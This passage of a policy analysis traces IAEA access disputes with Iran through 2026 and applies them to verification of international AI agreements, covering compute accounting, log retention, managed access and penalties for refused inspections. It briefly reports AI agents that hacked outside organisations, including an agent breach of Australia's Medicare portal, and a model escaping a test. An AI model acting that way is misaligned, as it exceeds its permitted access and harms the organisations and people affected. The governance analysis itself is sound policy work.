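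On 19 June the Board adopted a resolution proposed by Britain, France and Germany. It called on Iran to provide prompt access but set no deadline or penalty. Iran agreed 68 days later, after Grossi travelled to Tehran. Six days before the agreement, the United States had tried to start snapback, although it had left the deal two years earlier. Most of the Security Council rejected the attempt, and Iran may have agreed to access partly to avoid giving Washington a new argument.

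The joint statement of 26 August (IAEA, 2020) protected both sides' legal positions. Iran was giving access "voluntarily", so it did not have to admit it had been wrong to refuse. The IAEA said that, on the information available to it, it had no further questions and no further requests to visit undeclared places. Iran could present this as the end of the matter, but the agency could ask again if it learned something new.

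The agency visited one place soon after the agreement and the other in the last week of September, as Rappler reported. The table measures time from the first request for access. It also includes two dates from the JCPOA's timetable, although that timetable did not apply.

| Date in 2020 | Day | What happened, or would have happened under the JCPOA |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 January | 0–1 | The IAEA asks to enter both places; Iran refuses |
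| 19 February | 24 | Iran would have had to comply |
| 24 April | 89 | UN sanctions would have returned if a complainant had used every deadline without an extension |
| 16 May | 111 | The two sides hold their second round of talks in Tehran |
| 19 June | 145 | The Board calls for prompt access |
| 26 August | 213 | Iran agrees to the visits |
| 28–30 September | 246–248 | Inspectors take samples at the second place |

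The wait for access to the second site was about ten times the JCPOA's 24-day limit. This excludes the half-year of unanswered questions before January, which the JCPOA procedure would not have counted either.

Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at both places, according to the IAEA (2025). The intelligence had therefore led them to places worth inspecting, unless someone had planted the particles, as Iran later suggested. The eight-month delay probably did little extra damage to the evidence, because the clean-ups at both sites had begun before the agency asked for access. But Iran had learned that it could refuse access for most of a year and receive only a critical resolution.

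### From missing answers to a finding of non-compliance

The visits settled the dispute over entry, but Iran's answers about the uranium's origin and current location did not satisfy the agency. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that inspectors have made no visits under it since. They have also had no access since that month to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so the agency cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has.

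Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1 that day. This rule requires a state to send the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older version normally let a state wait until 180 days before the first nuclear material was due to arrive, so inspectors might not learn of a new plant until it was nearly ready. The IAEA holds that Iran had no right to go back to the older version.

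On 31 May 2025 Grossi sent the Board a long assessment of the unresolved questions. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that the agency now directly linked the four sites it had been investigating since 2019 to the missing nuclear material. On 12 June the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material.

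The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They had to cancel because Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

### Snapback and the end of the deal

The United States joined the attacks on 22 June by striking three nuclear sites, and the attacks ended on 24 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. So at first, Iran was not the only obstacle to access. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

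The IAEA normally checks highly enriched uranium every month, because a state could divert enough for a bomb and quickly convert it for use in a weapon. On 30 July 2025, the agency wrote to remind Iran that this check was overdue (IAEA, 2025). Iran received a technical team in August and allowed two inspections at the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 27 and 28 August. But the IAEA (2025) reported in September that Iran had sent no accounts of its nuclear material.

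At the end of August, Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day snapback process. They had offered to postpone it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on practical steps for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones. Iran promised a report on the damaged facilities and the material in them.

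The Cairo agreement did not stop UN sanctions from returning on 28 September. Iran's president said the country would stay in the NPT, but Iran announced that it would suspend the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The threat of snapback may have helped persuade Iran to promise access, but once the Europeans had carried out the threat, they could no longer use it to make Iran keep the promise.

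The six older resolutions that came back into force require Iran to suspend all enrichment, and the Council wanted the IAEA to verify that it did. The inspectors therefore formally had more to check than before, even though Iran was giving them much less access.

The deal's planned expiry added a legal dispute. Resolution 2231, as reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), was to end in full on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's Adoption Day. Iran, Russia and China rejected the snapback as invalid and held that all UN restrictions had lapsed on that date. The Western governments say the older resolutions remain in force. If the snapback was valid, the deal's terms support the Western position, because according to SIPRI's summary the ten-year expiry applied only if the older provisions had not been reinstated first. On either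 view, the JCPOA had ended, and the 24-day procedure ended with it, about five years early.

On 20 November the IAEA's Board passed a resolution asking Grossi to report regularly on Iran's uranium stockpile and centrifuges. Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day. Araghchi blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation, but a week earlier the agency had reported that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

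By February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into each undamaged facility at least once since the bombing, except a power plant still under construction, Newsday reported.

### The war of 2026 and an ambiguous accord

In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that all declared material was still in peaceful use. Iran answered on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

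Four days later the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium there. Only a visit could have shown whether the vehicles were moving uranium, clearing rubble or strengthening the entrance. Iran replied the same day that the complex, like the new enrichment plant, had come under illegal attack.

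The agency then offered to examine the plant's design information at the Iranian atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran, if possible with a visit to the plant immediately afterwards. This would have let Iran begin with documents before taking inspectors to a bombed site. The two sides had not agreed on the proposal by 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and the IAEA stopped its inspections a second time.

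In mid-June the United States and Iran signed an interim 14-point memorandum of agreements in principle, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The memorandum opened 60 days of talks on the harder questions, including the nuclear programme. Within days the two sides were interpreting its inspection terms in opposite ways.

Grossi said that complying with the accord required access for the IAEA (Reuters, *Iran Deal Grants Access to Nuclear Inspectors, IAEA Chief Says*, 2026). Gharib Abadi, now deputy foreign minister, said Iran had no plan to admit inspectors to the bombed sites. He said that question belonged in a final agreement and depended on Washington actually ending all its sanctions (Xinhua, *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections*, 2026). President Donald Trump threatened to cancel the technical talks if Iran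 kept inspectors out (ANI, *IAEA Chief Hopes to Inspect Iran Nuclear Sites Soon*, 2026).

Agreements in principle can be read both ways, much as "initial and subsequent entries" could be in Iraq. The governments also disagreed about the order of events. Iran wanted sanctions relief before it gave up control over access, while Washington wanted inspections during the talks, when their results could still affect the terms. The 60 days ended in August without inspectors at the bombed sites.

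### Back to the Security Council

In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and China, Russia and Niger voted against, according to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026). In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Sonia Farrey said on behalf of Britain, France, Germany and the United States that the IAEA's statute had required a referral since the June 2025 finding, and that the Board had waited more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate.

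The Council met on 27 October, and Grossi asked Iran for access without further delay. But Russia and China could veto any new penalty, so observers saw the referral as largely symbolic, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The governments pressing Iran had few peaceful penalties left to threaten, because they had already restored the UN sanctions and the United States was blockading Iran by sea.

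Inspectors visited only one facility, Bushehr, between the renewed war in February and the IAEA's report of 13 November. They went in early June and again from 12 to 15 September.

### What the agency lost sight of

When the bombing began in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, the most sensitive part being 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that part and estimated the rest from operating records. By the November report, 518 days after the attacks began, the agency had missed about 17 monthly checks.

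Inspectors had lost what they call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where monitored material is. To restore it, Grossi said in June 2026, they would first check whether the IAEA's seals were intact and whether anything was missing. An intact seal on an intact container could be enough to restore the record for that container. If the bombing had buried or broken the containers, inspectors would have to recover, weigh and sample what was left.

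The kind of subtraction UNSCOM used for Iraq's weapons might then reveal a shortage that nobody could explain. If inspectors found, hypothetically, 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, the missing 40.9 kilograms would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235 if enriched to 60%, close to the 25 kilograms the IAEA uses as its yardstick for one bomb. The subtraction would not show whether explosions had scattered the material in the tunnels or somebody had taken it away. Iraq had created a similar gap by destroying weapons in secret, but in Iran the attackers may have caused part of the unrecorded destruction.

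FDD wrote in September that Iran was not believed to have recovered the uranium from its bombed sites. If that is right, the immediate danger is smaller than the lack of checks suggests. But the judgement depends on watching the sites from outside, and the IAEA cannot confirm it.

The agency also does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is, what condition it is in or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in the tunnel complex. Iran says the plant was attacked, but nobody can check this without knowing its location. Since the agency cannot count Iran's centrifuges either, it cannot rule out that Iran has both surviving uranium and a place to enrich it further. The agency has no proof that Iran has both, and the bombing may have destroyed the plant.

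### Is inspection impossible?

Iran argues that the countries demanding inspections made them impossible. *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025), by Iran's ambassador, attributed the situation to the American and Israeli attacks. In September 2026 Iran called it "irrational" to expect normal safeguards under continuous aggression, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). In November it told the IAEA that it could not even discuss resuming inspections while Trump was publicly threatening further attacks.

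Iran was also worried about how information on its nuclear programme might be used. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (AP, 2026) reports that the United States had offered up to $20 million for such information, and that Iran asked the agency to make sure nobody disclosed or exploited what it learned. Iran said it was firmly committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions allowed.

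The four Western governments answered on 19 November that no technical reason kept inspectors away and that the inspectors had long been ready to return. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but holds that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Najafi replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

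Both sides can be right about the obstacle they describe. Inspectors may be able to enter a damaged tunnel safely while Iran still has reason to fear what will follow their visit. Bushehr is only a partial test, but it shows that physical danger does not explain the whole pattern of access. Iran reported attacks on that site on four dates in March and April 2026, and a structure about 350 metres from the reactor was damaged, yet Iran admitted inspectors there in June and September.

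Secrecy better explains why Iran allowed inspections at Bushehr but not of its highly enriched uranium. Bushehr is a well-known power plant that runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, and FDD says Russia insisted on the inspections there. The location and condition of the highly enriched uranium are much more valuable secrets, because an enemy could use them to choose its next targets. A government would hide these facts whether it meant to build a weapon or only wanted to protect the uranium from bombs or bargain with it, so Iran's refusal to reveal them is weak evidence of its intentions.

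This defence is weaker for the undamaged laboratories, because inspectors had visited them after the first bombing and already knew where they were. Iran could also have started cooperating without exposing everything at once. The IAEA had offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design information in Tehran, and in November it encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures". By early December 2026 there was no report that Iran had acted on either proposal or that inspectors had returned to a bombed site.

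## How a state could shield its AI developers

No international body can currently demand entry to an AI developer. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA. It would begin by testing new models and would try out inspections of data centres only in its fifth and last phase. A state that wanted to shield its AI companies therefore has no international inspectors to refuse, and the experience of Iraq and Iran applies only by analogy.

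### What inspectors would ask to see

Inspectors would want to know which models a company had trained, what those models could do and whether the company had tested them as agreed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. For most such rules, they argue, the main task is to identify the models, data and code involved, so that inspectors can test them. That would require several kinds of evidence:

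- **Data centres:** the buildings that house the chips, with their power supply and cooling.
- **Chips:** the specialised processors on which companies train and run models.
- **Training logs:** records of what the chips computed, when, and with which data and code.
- **Model weights:** the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has a copy can run it.
- **Internal test results:** the company's own measurements of what a model can do, including anything dangerous.
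- **Staff:** the people who built, tested and approved the model.

Baker and colleagues rate the physical footprint of chips and electricity as relatively large, of skilled staff as medium, and of data and algorithms as small. The table adds estimates of what inspectors could lose in a dispute lasting 24 days, the limit in the Iran deal.

| Evidence | Physical footprint | What inspectors could lose in 24 days |
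|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power supply | Large | Almost nothing |
| Chips | Large in bulk | Perhaps some chips, but hardly thousands without a trace |
| Staff | Medium | Candour, more than the people themselves |
| Model weights | Small | Certainty about which copies exist and where |
| Internal test results | Small | The company's own copies |
| Training logs and usage records | Small | Potentially everything, sometimes through routine deletion |

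### What stays visible

Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). That is roughly the power needed for 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the cooling equipment for so many chips is hard to mistake. The figure comes from a single open study, whose method found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a state might be able to hide a larger site.

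Purchase records are better evidence of who owns AI chips than of where the chips are. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but it located only 15%, partly because it looked only for the largest sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, because a developer can spread its training over many sites. Tracking is easier because few companies make the chips. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear item.

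A government could hardly deny that a large data centre exists. But inspectors could not learn what its chips had been used for by counting them, because training a banned model leaves no trace on a chip comparable to uranium dust. Power measurements can help distinguish training from ordinary use, though Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when a well-resourced state wants to mislead the inspectors.

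One answer is compute accounting, which resembles the subtraction UNSCOM used for Iraq's missiles:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours that confirmed work accounts for

Suppose a site has 20,000 chips and inspectors examine a 90-day period. The chips could have run for 20,000 × 24 × 90 = 43.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm how 38.9 million were used, about 4.3 million remain, enough to run 2,000 chips for the whole period. The gap might be a secret project, idle time or bad bookkeeping. A measurement error of 5% is equivalent to 1,000 chips at this site, but 10,000 at a site ten times as large.

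### What can disappear

Compute accounting works only if someone kept the logs. Engineers can protect a log by including in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that any later change breaks the chain. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an action nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain. *AuditWeave* (2026) notes that a chained log makes tampering detectable but doesn't prevent it, and recommends depositing the latest fingerprint with an independent service. A company would have to do that before a dispute began, because a fingerprint taken on day 24 can't reveal changes made on day 3.

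Records of how customers use a model may be missing without any bad intent. Baker and colleagues note that some prominent AI companies offer "zero data retention", under which they do not keep what customers type. They also suggest that companies might store usage data for inspectors for only a few days, to protect privacy. If the limit were seven days, every record that existed at the start of a 24-day dispute would be deleted before the dispute ended. Iraq had to explain why it had no papers, but an AI company could point to its privacy policy. Cost is a poor excuse for deleting the data, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model.

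Weights also take up far less space than the huge magnets that inspectors chased in Iraq. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a drive of that size.

The weights would probably survive a dispute, because a developer is unlikely to destroy its most valuable asset. It would be harder to ensure that inspectors test the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model inside secure hardware that can confirm that the weights being tested match those in use. Even then, inspectors could not rule out other copies. Subtraction works for uranium and chips because a given kilogram or chip can be in only one place, but it does not work for weights, which can be copied.

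If the weights survive, inspectors can also repeat many of the company's internal tests. This would show them what the model can do, but they would need the original results or a witness to learn what the managers knew when they approved it.

Inspectors would probably have many potential witnesses at a large AI developer. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to a building the inspectors control, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informer. This would improve on the videotaped interviews in Iraq. But a small, loyal team might still keep a secret, and as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people may know enough to reveal one.

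### What a government could say

National security is probably the strongest ground for refusing inspections. A data centre may run classified work alongside commercial work, and an inspection could give a thief or a rival state a way in. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, answers part of this worry by pointing out that nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

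Weights are harder to protect from inspectors than secret locations, because an inspector who copies the weights has the model itself, not just knowledge of a site such as a centrifuge hall. Baker and colleagues would therefore keep inspectors away from the weights and have a computer that both sides trust report only whether the model complies. A yes or no is one bit of information, while the two terabytes in the example above are 16 trillion bits. They warn that even a few kilobytes might give away a valuable algorithm.

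Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they studied would take years to develop. A government that refused access today could say truthfully that nobody has shown how to test its best models without endangering them. It would have less excuse for refusing to let inspectors count chips or install cameras, because neither needs new technology.

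Protecting trade secrets overlaps with protecting national security, because a method that improves one company's models would also help a foreign rival. Iran's safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to protect commercial information, and an AI agreement could require the same of its inspectors. But the people best able to understand a developer's methods often work for its competitors or may do so later. UNSCOM had a similar problem when it borrowed experts from national weapons laboratories.

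Privacy is a good reason to stop inspectors from reading customers' conversations, which may include medical records or government secrets, but it does not explain a refusal to show inspectors the building. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping conversation data in the customer's own country, or letting large customers store their own logs and submit them on request.

A government can also cite its own laws. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. A Chinese developer might therefore be unable to comply with a foreign demand even if it wanted to. It is unclear whether an international inspectorate would count as a law enforcement body. Because the authorities can approve a transfer, the decision is the government's,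 and it could refuse while describing the refusal as a legal obligation. Under the general law of treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty, so this defence would be much weaker if China had agreed to inspections in a treaty.

Honest governments could also make any of these arguments, so a refusal would again be weak evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, or could treat the refusal itself as a breach of procedure. The absence of stockpiles in Iraq is a good argument for the second option, because a breach of procedure can have consequences without anyone claiming to know what inspectors would have found.

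### The EU's powers over foreign developers

The EU's AI Act, which applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, is the closest existing equivalent to a cross-border inspection right. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate models and request access to them under Article 92, and order corrective measures under Article 93. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

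The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The first difficult case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations that summer. The AI Office asked both companies for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Soares (2026)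 reported in September, in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that legal experts were already asking how far the EU's powers extend.

The Commission also has limited means to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face from a company blog post, as reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

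The Act's strength comes from the European market, so a company that earns a lot there has more reason to answer questions than one with few European customers. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the uses a state would most want to shield. None of these reports describes a government telling a company not to answer, or the Commission forcing a company to open a model. So far the EU has tested how companies respond to questions, which is much easier than overcoming a state's refusal.

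### Three events of 2026

Three other events of 2026 offer small-scale evidence about secrecy and delay at AI companies. In none of them did a state block inspectors.

The first is the closest to an inspection, although Anthropic allowed it voluntarily. Staff of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October to estimate how fast its models were improving. They conducted about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the pace was probably about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025.

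METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it could also publish criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

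Managed access worked fairly well here. METR saw the evidence, Anthropic kept its secrets, and the public learned the main conclusions. But outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An international inspectorate with the same terms would have to ask governments to impose penalties based on evidence they could not see. The Security Council was divided over Iraq even when UNSCOM could tell it much more.

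A government cannot request access over an incident it has not heard of. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was at least two months, longer than the whole 24-day procedure, and logs with a short storage period could be deleted before that procedure starts.

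The third event shows how a security agency might become involved. In early December *The New York Times* reported, according to a summary on Digg, that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in existing cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

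The request was clearly protective, since a leaked weakness could help attackers. It also shows how quickly a company's research results can become a national security matter. If foreign inspectors later asked for the same files, Washington would have a serious reason to refuse, and fewer employees would know what the files contained.

### Where the analogy breaks

Baker's study of nuclear arms control found similarities with AI. In both fields, inspectors must check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and keep track of equipment that also has peaceful uses. He also notes that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection, which led governments to strengthen the rules. The differences between the two fields mostly weaken an AI inspector's position.

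Iraq was obliged to admit inspectors because it had lost a war, and Iran because it had signed an agreement. The governments of AI developers have accepted no such obligation. The leading developers are also mainly American and Chinese, and the United States and China can veto Security Council measures against themselves, such as the threats the Council made against Iraq or the sanctions it could restore on Iran.

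When a private company develops the AI, it is less clear who is refusing inspection. Iraq and Iran ran the disputed programmes themselves. An AI company might welcome inspectors while its government keeps them out, or it might ask its government for protection from a demand it finds inconvenient. The company's customers, investors and employees could also press it to cooperate, whereas Iraq's weapons scientists could not press their government in this way.

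Delays harm inspections more when the technology changes quickly. If METR's estimate is right, a 24-day wait at Anthropic allows about as much progress as 48 days did at the earlier pace. The model in dispute might no longer be the company's most capable one by the time inspectors arrive.

Governments have also not agreed on how much computing would justify an inspection, so AI inspectors would have no equivalent of the IAEA's figure for the uranium in one bomb. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that any limit would have to fall as developers learn to achieve the same results with less computing. Inspectors would then have to ask for access to smaller sites, which are harder to find.

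## An access procedure for AI developers, tested against both cases

Any AI agreement that includes inspections needs rules for what happens when a government refuses one. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for such agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections (visits to a suspected site at another party's request) and five protect whistleblowers. They left the question of how governments would settle disputes or respond to violations for later work.

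*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern it. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but the articles on inspections, disputes and the use of force have no clause specifically on refused entry.

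| Design choice | Iraq | Iran under the JCPOA | The 2025 draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | UNSCOM's own judgement | The IAEA's written reasons | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities |
| Preserving evidence | A ban on moving or destroying it | No specific duty during a dispute | No moving chips without approval; searches of people and vehicles leaving the site |
| Time limit | None | 24 days from the access request | 24 hours from the Council's decision |
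| Who decides | UNSCOM | Five votes out of eight | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Protecting secrets | Special rules for some sites | Arrangements agreed with the IAEA | Inspectors whom both sides approve |
| Penalty for a refusal | Condemnation, sanctions, force | Return of all UN sanctions | None specific; general measures up to force |
| End of the rights | No end date | 15 years, but 10 for snapback | No end date; 12 months' notice to withdraw |

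### What may trigger a request

UNSCOM did not have to give reasons for its visits, which protected its informants but let Iraq call any visit a provocation. Because the IAEA had to give reasons, Iran could dispute the agency's sources for months.

An AI inspectorate could tell the host state immediately which site and which rule are in question, and show the evidence only to a judge bound to secrecy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests international search warrants, possibly approved by a judge appointed with the host state's consent. The state should give that consent when it joins the agreement, because otherwise it could stall by rejecting one judge after another.

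A right to demand entry may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request short-notice challenge inspections that no member may refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever requested one. Nobody seems to have invoked the JCPOA's 24-day procedure either. One likely reason is that a request amounts to a public accusation. Random visits would avoid this problem, and inspectors could hide a visit based on a tip among them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic and surprise inspections as feasible today, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

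### A duty to preserve evidence

In Iraq, inspectors waiting outside a sensitive site could film people burning documents but could not stop them.

The draft treaty handles the physical side of this problem fairly well. Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and cannot destroy them without supervision. While inspectors wait for entry, officials may search anyone leaving the site. These rules would have helped with the trucks at Fallujah, but they would not catch someone sending a model out over a network. Sending a two-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second. The article on challenge inspections also does not require anyone to keep logs.

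A preservation duty for AI would therefore have to stop automatic deletion, protect every saved version of a model and forbid new large training runs. Scher proposes that high-risk developers keep auditable records and perhaps a signed ledger of their code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. A monitor on that connection might at least record that terabytes of data had left. Developers would have to install such equipment long before any dispute.

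The duty should begin with the inspectors' first question, because a clean-up may start long before they ask to enter. At Marivan in Iran, demolition began about half a year before inspectors asked to enter.

### When the clock starts

A short time limit does not protect evidence by itself. Iraq needed only three days to clear the uranium equipment from Abu Ghraib. But an honest operator needs some time to find the right staff, shield classified work and agree where inspectors may go. A limit of 72 hours seems reasonable, provided the operator has to preserve the evidence in the meantime.

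The draft's 24-hour limit is shorter, but it starts only when the Executive Council calls for the inspection, and the Council has no deadline for deciding. A party may also raise its concern with the suspected state first, and that state then has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. The resulting delay could resemble the one under the JCPOA, whose 24-day limit didn't count an earlier exchange of questions that had no time limit. If the 72 hours start with the first notice and the judge has to rule within them, neither side can prolong the dispute before the limit takes effect.

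### Who decides

The draft's most serious weakness is that the Council must approve a challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring inspectors from both countries to be present and to approve any training run above 10^22 operations. But this requirement applies to declared runs, and challenge inspections are needed mainly for undeclared ones.

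The JCPOA let a majority outvote Iran, but after the United States left, the Western members were one vote short of the number required. An AI agreement could avoid that problem by requiring a majority of the remaining members. It could also exclude the accused state from the vote, but in a council of two this would make its main rival the only judge. A judge from a third country would be more acceptable. Alternatively, inspections could go ahead unless a majority voted to stop them. A deadlock would then allow the inspection, much as a deadlock in the Security Council allowed the snapback of sanctions on Iran.

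### Managed access

Iraq kept inventing new kinds of protected site, so an AI agreement should list the sites with special rules, and their boundaries, when a state joins. Scher and Thiergart expect physical inspections to be politically difficult at data centres that run a government's classified networks. They also point out that more than 80% of data centre power goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who look only for AI chips could stay out of many buildings.

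Baker and colleagues describe how inspections could become more intrusive in stages if a yes-or-no test gave an ambiguous result. First the test could reveal more, then the developer's own employees could examine the developer's declarations, and inspectors would read the code only if both steps failed. An honest state would have little reason to refuse the yes-or-no test, so refusing it would be stronger evidence of a violation than turning inspectors away at the gate.

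The draft lets the inspected state approve inspectors from standing lists. This could prevent a dispute like Iraq's over American inspectors, as long as the state cannot withdraw its approval after it receives a request.

Its rules on information are less reassuring. Inspectors may report only what is relevant to the agreement, but the treaty's technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. Other countries could reasonably suspect that the AI inspectors were working for American and Chinese intelligence. After the espionage affair in Iraq, Amorim's panel recommended nearly the opposite arrangement, with intelligence flowing only from governments to inspectors.

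### Penalties that fit one refusal

The Security Council had few penalties for Iraq between condemnation and bombing, and snapback was out of proportion to a dispute over one building in Iran. The travel ban on Iraqi officials was weak, but Iraq could end it quickly by giving access.

Published proposals include several intermediate penalties. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings with closer investigation, a precautionary pause in computing and partial penalties. Belfield would let countries import the most advanced chips only if they comply with the safeguards of his proposed AI agency. The table combines these ideas into a possible sequence of responses to one refusal, with illustrative timings.

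| Time since first notice | Measure | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | The inspectorate records a procedural breach and treats all the site's computing as unexplained | Entry |
| 4 days | The operator must switch off the site's AI chips | Entry, with the records intact |
| 14 days | Suppliers stop selling chips to the operator | The same |
| 30 days | Suppliers stop selling chips to the whole country | Entry, and an explanation for any missing records |
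| 60 days | Members vote on wider sanctions | A further vote |

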